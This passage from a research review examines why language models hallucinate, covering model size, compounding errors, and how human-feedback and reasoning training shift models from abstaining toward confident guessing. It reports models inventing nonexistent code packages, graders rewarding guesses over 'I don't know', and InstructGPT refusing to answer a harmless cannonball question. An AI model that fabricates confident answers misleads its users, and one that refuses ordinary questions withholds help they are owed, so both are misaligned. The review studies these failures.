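Invalid examples remove the obstacle. If the learner in the number example is told that −10 is invalid, it can infer that the minimum is −9. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, a learner that also sees labelled invalid ones can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidate languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining may help real models in a similar way.

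*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows an algorithm to make invalid statements forever, as long as their share stays below a set limit. Raising the limit can make more collections of languages learnable. For certain collections, though, no limit is high enough, and an adversary can choose the examples so that a given algorithm never produces a correct string. These results concern error rates, but against an adversary rather than on the questions people ask.

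### How much a model can compute in one pass

A standard language model makes one pass through its network to produce each token. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that the computation in a pass is limited. They take it to grow in proportion to *N*² × *d* for an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, regardless of the question. On their system, a small Llama model always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

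They then apply the time-hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that some problems can be solved within a larger time limit but not a smaller one. They conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate when a task needs more computation than a pass allows. They count even a response that happens to be correct as a hallucination, because the model can't have carried out the task properly.

One of their examples doesn't fit this argument. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes about *n*³ steps. But a prompt that writes out both matrices contains at least 2*n*² tokens, so by their formula the model performs more than *n*⁴ operations, which exceeds the *n*³ or so it needs.

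A more general objection is that a model makes another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps makes 10,000 passes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each pass has the same limit. But a computer processor also does very little in each step and can still run long calculations. Banerjee and colleagues even rely on a result that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can simulate any computer program, which it can do only with an unlimited number of steps.

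Sikka and Sikka are right that real models can do only a limited amount of computation. Listing every 50-character string made from two letters would take about 10¹⁵ lines, far more than any chatbot could produce. But a model that can't finish a task can still avoid making a false statement by replying that the list is too long or writing a short program to produce it.

They also argue that one model can't reliably check another's work, because checking can be harder than the original task. For example, a checker that may use no shortcuts, as they specify, would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. For other hard problems, checking is easy. Finding which numbers in a long list add up to a given total can be very slow, but anyone can check a proposed answer by adding them up.

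### What determines the error rate

Das and Srivastava distinguish between results about the rate of hallucination and results that show only that it exists. The singleton bound is about the rate, while the diagonal and halting-problem proofs show only that errors exist and so are compatible with a rate of one in three or one in a trillion.

A recent theorem about memory is more relevant to how often models hallucinate. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a model that stores random facts to a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter saves space by not storing the items in full, so it sometimes reports that an item is in the set when it isn't. Guo and Li prove that when a model has too little memory and true facts are rare among plausible claims, the most memory-efficient strategy is to give high confidence to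 some false claims rather than forget facts or abstain, even with perfect data and training.

This is a more practical concern than the halting problem, because every real model has limited memory and has to store arbitrary facts. But the limit depends on how much memory the model has for those facts, so a larger model can better separate true claims from false ones. The theorem also describes the best use of memory under one particular measure of error, so a developer who cares more about avoiding false claims can accept a model that recalls fewer facts.

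The computability proofs don't give a hallucination rate because none of them establishes how often people ask the questions that defeat a model. They also can't explain the most familiar fabrications. A short lookup table could give a stranger's birthday or the meaning of PGGB without a long calculation or a solution to the halting problem. Suzuki and colleagues therefore attribute hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the training data or the algorithm, including limits on computation, all of which developers can improve.

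## Model size: what larger models get right and what they still invent

A larger model can store more facts, so it has to guess less often. This doesn't necessarily make it better at recognising when it is guessing. In the experiments so far, larger models recall many more facts and more often recognise that a task is impossible, but they improve much less at recognising that a plausible name doesn't refer to anything real.

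Few studies compare models that differ only in size. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that "larger and more instructable" models had become less reliable, but those models also differed in training.

### Misconceptions and rare facts in older models

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models with questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. A model that is better at predicting human writing can also be better at reproducing the false beliefs in it.

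The smaller models also gave less informative answers, which are less likely to be false. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also did worse when they only had to choose from a list of answers. But these models date from 2021, and misconceptions are an unusual case because the training text repeats them many times.

Models struggle with rare facts because their training text hardly mentions them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned the people, places or things in both a trivia question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models were better at rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

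### How many facts fit in a model

A fact takes up a measurable amount of space. Someone's birthday is one of 365 days, so recording it takes about 8.5 bits (2 to the power 8.5 is roughly 365). *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on controlled sets of facts could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a birthday needs just over four parameters, plus whatever it takes to store the person's name. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

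That figure is a ceiling, and a model reaches it only if training repeats the facts often enough. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured how far models fall short with less repetition. They trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, using only facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. Each entry in this database has three parts, such as an album, the relation "track" and the name of a song. No fact appeared in more than one entry. The researchers tested the models by giving them the first two parts of an entry and having them complete the third. They counted a completion as a hallucination if it matched no answer in the training data, and the models had no way to decline to answer.

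Larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less when the training data was held fixed. The best model still got about 5% of the facts in its training data wrong, or 1.5% when it always gave its most probable answer. No model's hallucination rate fell below 50% on facts missing from the training data. This fits the singleton bound, which extra parameters don't change.

Reaching even 5% took at least 20 passes through the data, when developers usually made one or a few. It also took a model about ten times larger than the standard rule for balancing size against data recommended. Adding more facts without enlarging the model raised the hallucination rate, because there was more to memorise. Ordinary text is probably easier for models to learn from, as Hron and colleagues point out, because it repeats many facts in different words.

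Li (2026) finds in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model's size still largely determines how many obscure facts it can recall. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest cover such things as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Among 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The gain was about 30 points at the fourth level but only 2 at the seventh and hardest, where even the best models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly.

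The test is partly circular. Li assigned questions to levels by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This selection favours a smooth rise with size, so 16 points may be too high.

Li's comparison over time is harder to explain that way. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored no higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. On reasoning tests, by contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three and a half months, by one estimate. Better training has evidently let small models match larger ones in reasoning but not in factual knowledge.

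These results don't measure fabrication directly, because Li gave a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". But greater knowledge means fewer wrong answers even if the hallucination rate stays the same. At a hallucination rate of 80%, a 16-point gain in accuracy would mean about 13 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

### Right subject, wrong details

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted false answers directly. They picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database, and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each. The overview had to include three particular details, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. An automatic checker first compared each answer with a description of the subject. It recorded a mismatch as a failure to recognise the subject, and checked the three details only if the answer matched.

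Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for the larger proprietary models. Errors of detail fell much less, from about 52% to 27% of the details checked. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are good at identifying what to discuss but still struggle to retain the specifics.

The companies behind the proprietary models don't disclose their sizes, and those models differ from the small ones in much besides size. The full results, however, include two pairs from the same families:

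| Model | Questions declined | Subject not recognised (share of attempts) | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 38.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |

In both pairs, the larger model failed to recognise the subject much less often, but its errors of detail fell by less. Between the smaller and larger gpt-oss models, recognition failures fell by more than half and errors of detail by only a fifth. In the Llama pair, recognition failures fell by three quarters and errors of detail by about half.

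Factors other than size also matter a great deal. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are almost the same size, yet the first failed to recognise the subject in 55% of its attempts and the second in 27%. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, failed in 24% of its attempts, more than twice the rate of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Kimi declined fewer than 1% of the questions, while that Llama model declined 38%, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

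As models improve, they also make fewer errors per answer. Among answers that got the subject right, the share with two or three bad details fell from 53% for the small models to 19% for the larger proprietary ones. The share with exactly one bad detail was 40% for the larger models, and the published changes imply that it was about 34% for the small ones. Readers are less likely to distrust an answer with one mistake among several correct statements than one that is wrong throughout.

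The checker also counts omitted details as incorrect, so the true rate of invented details is probably lower than the table suggests. Its verdicts match those of human judges 79% of the time on subjects and 88% on details.

Later models can get details right that earlier models made up. Li's example is USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly reported that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

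### Impossible tasks and packages that don't exist

Unlike the questions in *KGHaluBench*, the programming requests in *Refusing the Impossible* have no correct answers. The researchers wrote 270 of these requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Some of the requests contradict a theorem or themselves. One asks for a program that counts the different items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory, which is impossible because the memory needed grows with the number of different items. Others name something plausible that doesn't exist, often a package (ready-made code that programmers install by name). A third group misspells the names of real packages. The best response is usually to point out the problem. Any response that supplies the impossible or invented code counts as a hallucination, even if the model first warns that the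 request may be impossible.

| Share of requests that led to a hallucination | Up to 7B | 14–32B | 80B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent names | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| – of which JavaScript (npm) and Rust (crates) packages | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspellings and other altered tasks | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| All requests | 77% | 51% | 40% |

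One request was about `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that has never existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, usage instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

A model can recognize that a request breaks a famous theorem if it has learned a rule that textbooks often repeat, but recognizing that a package doesn't exist takes something close to a complete list of real packages, since training text seldom mentions names that nobody has used. Kalavasis and colleagues found a similar difficulty in learning from valid examples alone. Misspelled package names are easier to catch because they resemble names the model has learned. Models invented code for 14% of them, compared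 with 94% of the fictional JavaScript packages.

The size groups in the table also differ in age and compression. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The researchers ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, and ran the larger ones at full precision. Some of the improvement may therefore come from newer training or the absence of compression rather than from size.

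The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe, and they tied at 46% overall. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on plausible names (80% against 79%). Yet the same pair differed widely in *KGHaluBench*. This may be because each model uses only part of its network for any given token. The larger model has almost six times as many parameters in total but uses only about 40% more of them per token, so it can store many more facts without doing much more computation.

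The result was different for a second pair, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B, which both date from 2024 and both ran in compressed form. The larger model hallucinated on 37% of requests and the smaller on 69%. Because the two pairs had conflicting results, nobody can say how much a given increase in size would help. A larger model from a different family may not hallucinate less either, since DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on 53% of requests, more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

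Only MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did substantially better on plausible names, inventing code for 31% of them and for 50% of the JavaScript and Rust packages. Its reasoning also ran so long that it reached its output limit without answering on 28 of 361 prompts. Its results suggest that failure on invented names isn't inevitable, but long reasoning seems to have helped more than size did, since the larger DeepSeek model failed on all the JavaScript and Rust packages.

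All these requests were deliberately unsolvable, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday coding. When the researchers changed 91 of the requests just enough to make them solvable, the models fabricated something in 5% of their responses, and four of the five largest models did so in 2% or fewer.

### Whether small errors compound

An argument associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the errors are independent. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct at the end is then:

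P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. A model ten times as reliable, with an *e* of 0.01%, has a 90% chance, but at 10,000 tokens its chance also falls to 37%. On this account, a better model can write longer answers before it fails, but for any fixed *e* above zero, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

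The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. The probability of error varies from token to token, because finishing a common phrase is much easier than recalling a date. A model may also recover from a mistake by correcting it or by moving on to something it can state accurately. And errors may not be independent, since each word a model generates depends on the words before it. A false statement about where someone studied could lead to a false statement about who taught them.

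*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides data for testing these assumptions on whole claims rather than tokens. The preprint covers eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them answered without intermediate reasoning steps. A version of Claude with web search extracted the factual claims from their answers and labelled each as supported or unsupported by what it found.

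The claims in an answer are not independent. Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported 23% of the time after a supported claim and 65% of the time after an unsupported one. Part of this gap arises because a model's accuracy varies by topic, so unsupported claims are concentrated in answers on the topics where it is weaker. When Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both kinds of claim, the gap narrowed but remained large, at 29% and 50%.

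Clustering makes flawless answers more common than the formula implies. The 23% and 65% figures correspond to a long-run error rate of about 40%. If errors at that rate were independent, an answer with ten claims would have a 0.6% chance of containing no unsupported claim. With the clustering that Chakrabarti observed, the chance is nearer 6%. It falls more slowly as the answer gets longer, but the decline is still exponential, as in the formula.

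The models also often returned to supported claims after making an unsupported one. Qwen3-8B did so about a third of the time, but 95% of Qwen3-0.6B's claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported.

Chakrabarti nevertheless concludes that larger models are less reliable, because their answers deteriorate faster from beginning to end. The preprint measures this "degradation" as a relative increase. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rises by 153% over the course of an answer on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, whereas Qwen3-0.6B's rises by 14%. Multiplying the starting rates by these increases gives the rates at the end:

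| Qwen3 model | LongFact++: start | LongFact++: end | WildHallucinations: start | WildHallucinations: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 72% | 89.0% | 92% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 57% | 65.6% | 88% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49% | 58.8% | 82% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 42% | 49.8% | 87% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34% | 53.6% | 70% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28% | 45.0% | 85% |

On LongFact++, every increase in size lowers the rate of unsupported claims at both the start and the end of the answer. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate at the end is lower than the smallest three models' rates at either point, except that the 4-billion-parameter model starts slightly lower, at 26.5%. Calling the larger model "less reliable" is therefore misleading. Measuring the relative increase also makes models that start with high rates look better, because a rate of 63% cannot rise by 153%.

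Comparing odds, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, removes that limit. On LongFact++, the odds rise within an answer by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 3.1 for the largest, which gives Chakrabarti's finding some support. But the increase doesn't grow steadily with size, since the factor is about 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the 14-billion one. On a set of biographies, the odds show no consistent trend with size.

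The results are more concerning on WildHallucinations, which asks about subjects from real chatbot conversations. The largest Qwen3 model starts with about half the error rate of the smallest but loses most of that advantage by the end and finishes worse than the 14-billion-parameter model. The sample has only 48 subjects, and the checker counted a claim as unsupported if a fixed collection of about ten web pages didn't mention it. Later claims tend to be more specific, so the pages may omit them even when they are true.

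The order in which people and models present facts is a problem for all three tests. A biography usually begins with what someone is famous for and gets to lesser details later. Even if no error caused another, the later claims would be harder, so more of them would be wrong. Chakrabarti's statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty between topics, but not between claims within an answer.

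To show that errors cause further errors, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside a smaller one from the same family as the smaller one wrote. When the larger model gave a high probability to a word that the smaller one had underrated, the program steered the smaller model away from words whose probabilities differed unusually widely between the two. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% in six models.

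This suggests that many later errors are avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that earlier errors cause them. The procedure depends on a better-informed model, and Chakrabarti reports the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results. In a second version of the experiment, Chakrabarti steered the model only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and this prevented 21–60% of the second ones. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported without steering, so even a random disturbance could only have lowered the share of second claims that were unsupported.

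Compounding is probably real, but the data don't show how much of the deterioration it causes. They cover answers of a few hundred tokens from models much smaller than those most people use. If nothing checks the text along the way, the formula implies that a model can't write a long correct answer unless its error rate is practically zero. But a model that reviews its draft, or a program that tests the model's code, can lower *e* after the text is written.

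### Whether the remaining errors are harder to catch

Hron and colleagues also trained separate programs to detect their models' hallucinations. These detectors scored worse as model size increased, and the researchers concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

That result partly reflects how the score is calculated, because it depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, about 95% of its flags are justified. If only 5% are wrong, the same detector's flags are justified about 49% of the time. Precision therefore depends on how common hallucinations are, although Hron and colleagues state that their measure doesn't. Their finding still matters, because someone who checks a better model's flagged answers will spend more of their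 time on false alarms.

Chakrabarti tried a detector that compares 25 answers to the same prompt, on the assumption that a model's answers contradict each other when it is making things up. The detector's average score on unsupported claims fell as the models grew, meaning that larger models' answers contradicted those claims less. The score also fell when a model had already made one unsupported claim and went on to make another. The published scores cover only unsupported claims. Larger models' answers presumably contradict true claims less too, so the detector may still distinguish true claims from unsupported ones as well as before.

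## What human feedback and reasoning training do to fabrication

Post-training adds little factual knowledge to a model, but it changes what the model does when it doesn't know an answer. Whether the model fabricates less depends largely on what the training rewards. Human raters mark down the false claims they notice, which discourages fabrication. But when they can't check an answer, they tend to prefer one that sounds sure. Many automatic graders also give no credit for "I don't know".

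### How raters' choices change a model

The best-known early use of RLHF in a general-purpose model was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers.

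The reward model learns scores whose difference predicts which answer a rater would choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score should be about 1 point higher than B's, and if they choose it 95% of the time, about 3 points higher. The formula has no term for truth, so a false answer loses points only to the extent that raters notice the error or dislike something that tends to accompany it.

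Training on human feedback can push a model toward guessing or toward admitting ignorance, depending on how often raters catch errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time when they notice no error, but only 5% of the time when they do. A model whose guesses are right 10% of the time will score higher by guessing unless raters catch more than about 38% of its false answers. If they catch 90%, guessing scores higher only when the model is more than about 62% likely to be right.

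Raters can often catch a fabricated detail in a summary by comparing it with the source, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong birthday for someone they have never heard of. Their instructions matter too. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

### InstructGPT's mixed results

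In that evaluation, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21% on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. This is the result people usually cite as evidence that human feedback reduces hallucination.

However, the improvement came from training on the contractors' example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback undid part of it. A version of GPT-3 trained only on those examples hallucinated less than InstructGPT on the same tasks, although raters preferred InstructGPT's answers overall. One reason might be that fuller answers can please raters while leaving more room for error.

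InstructGPT also did somewhat better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. When both models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give an uninformative answer instead of a confident falsehood.

InstructGPT was sometimes too cautious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. But the model also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed some to experts. They think too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

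### The penalty for sounding unsure

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatically certain ones and were biased against expressions of doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, and it scored hedged statements lower still. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, whereas base models and models fine-tuned only on instructions did the opposite.

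Raters disliked hedging but did not especially favour emphatic certainty. That dislike is enough to encourage hallucination, because a false statement can mislead a reader without words like "certainly". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in automatic graders. Every reward model it tested favoured responses that stated high confidence, and language models trained with RLHF were overconfident on all five question sets.

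Preference training can also damage calibration for a reason unrelated to raters' taste. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. Pretraining teaches it to produce them in roughly those proportions, so anyone who asks repeatedly can see that it is unsure. If only correct answers are rewarded, the best strategy is to always give the likelier one. If the probabilities are accurate, this cuts wrong answers from 42% to 30%, but asking repeatedly no longer reveals the model's uncertainty.

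*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this with three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the fact that next-word prediction rewards accurate probabilities and preference optimisation doesn't. This problem comes from the training method, so it would remain even if raters never made a mistake.

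OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 fit this account, since the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. Calibration can still improve from one generation to the next. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on US medical licensing questions where its average confidence was 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two models differed in many other ways.

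### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers written by contractors may teach it to assert things it has no basis for, if it couldn't have given those answers itself. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They first used questions and answers from Wikidata to measure what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and sampled multiple answers. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

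The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5–10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the models had learned every example, accuracy was lower, and the loss grew with the share of unknown facts. A simple equation fitted the results well:

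accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned in fine-tuning, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are unknown, a model that learns only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that learns both halves should score about 36.4%.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. Before fine-tuning, its top choice was always the right answer on the easiest test questions. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of these questions correctly if training stopped early, but 55.8% after all 50 passes.

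The models always had to answer, so Gekhman and colleagues used lower accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. Their experiment also involved no reinforcement learning or human ratings. It shows that fine-tuning on unknown examples causes errors, and that developers can avoid them by stopping training earlier or removing those examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes 2024 work by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models imitated the responses they had learned for unknown training examples when they couldn't answer a question. A model trained to give specific names and dates for those examples will also give them when it doesn't know the answer.

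This is consistent with the InstructGPT result. In a closed-domain task the prompt contains the facts, so example answers can teach a model to stick to the prompt without requiring facts from outside it.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams and naming the largest city within a given distance of another. The researchers used 15 wordings for each task and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

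The later, more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues found that the hallucination rate, as defined earlier, rose sharply. Models didn't consistently avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, even though they got more of the hard ones wrong.

Nine pairs of models help separate the effect of post-training from that of size, because both models in each pair had the same pretraining. Here too, the post-trained versions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. But only the three LLaMA pairs involved human feedback. The six BLOOM pairs tested fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks, so the study can't show that human feedback specifically caused the change.

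Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as avoidant even when a base model continued the question with unrelated text, so the raw models' avoidance often didn't reflect caution. Post-training replaced some of these replies with admissions of ignorance, but it also turned many non-answers into plausible wrong answers. An irrelevant continuation is still less dangerous to a reader than a plausible error.

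In a separate experiment, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, and caught most errors only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Feedback from people like these would penalise wrong sums more reliably than wrong answers about geography.

### Rewards for right answers only

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually replaces the human rater with an automatic check. The model works through a maths problem, and a program gives it 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. "I don't know" also gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

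Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects refusals. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the model has to find it from the average of the rest without being told where the list starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

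On one set of unanswerable maths problems, training reduced the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30% to 8%. Across three test sets, the four models refused between 0% and 16% of questions after training. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of more than 80%, makes the change sound larger than it was, because none of the models had an average refusal rate above about 20% before training.

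Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The training algorithm stayed the same.

| Model | Refusals after standard training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

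These figures are for a set of unanswerable word problems written by people. The smallest model needed a 30% share before it learned to refuse. Accuracy on answerable maths usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

This is strong evidence that the lost refusals came from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They refused up to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, but every answerable question in the evaluation was mathematical or scientific. A model that had learned to refuse all trivia questions would have scored just as well. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model got no credit for correctly pointing out the missing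 information in other words.

Two experiments also link abstention to the reward used in training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models searched for counterexamples to mathematical conjectures. One reward scheme gave at least 0.1 points for any well-formed answer, even a wrong one, and deducted 0.2 for abstaining. The model trained with it abstained on 2% of test problems. The model trained with a scheme that gave no partial credit and treated abstaining as no worse than a wrong answer abstained on 10%. It could still abstain when a conjecture had no counterexample.

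*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded only for correctness abstained on fewer than 3% of questions, and on 6% of the hard ones. In its calibration tests, this kind of training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 53 to 46 percentage points, so in this case the reward left most of the existing overconfidence in place. Other reward schemes favour abstention, such as the one in *TruthRL* (2025), which deducts a point for a false answer but nothing for "I don't know".

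### Factual accuracy before and after reasoning training

A model that refuses less may still know as much as before. Developers' own results conflict on the separate question of whether reasoning training makes models worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They grouped the models by training. Some had learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning, some from reinforcement learning alone, and some only from a stronger model's worked examples, which is called distillation. Six of the pairs show the pattern:

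| Before → after | Reasoning training | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Examples, then reinforcement | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-32B → Z1-32B | Examples, then reinforcement | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| MiMo-7B → RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO | Reinforcement only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
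| Llama-3.1-8B → R1 distilled | Examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | Examples only | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse, except that one gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA. Average accuracy was 0.4 to 9.6 points lower for all five distilled models. Reinforcement learning was used in both the best and the worst group, so it can't by itself explain the losses.

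Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, although a model can also lose accuracy by declining more questions. They found that models trained by only one of the two methods tended to repeat the same flawed reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. MiMo's collapse on TriviaQA may therefore reflect a failure to reach a proper final answer more than a loss of knowledge. The groups also differ in model size, developer and training data, so the order of training may not explain their different results.

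The choice of test can reverse the result for the same pair of models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, along with other pairs, and reported much more hallucination on all three of its benchmarks after reasoning training. In one of these benchmarks, the model judges two candidate answers, and a wrong judgement counts as a hallucination. In 200 cases from that benchmark, most errors came from faulty reasoning steps. R1 could therefore recall more facts than V3 and still choose the wrong answer because of faulty reasoning.

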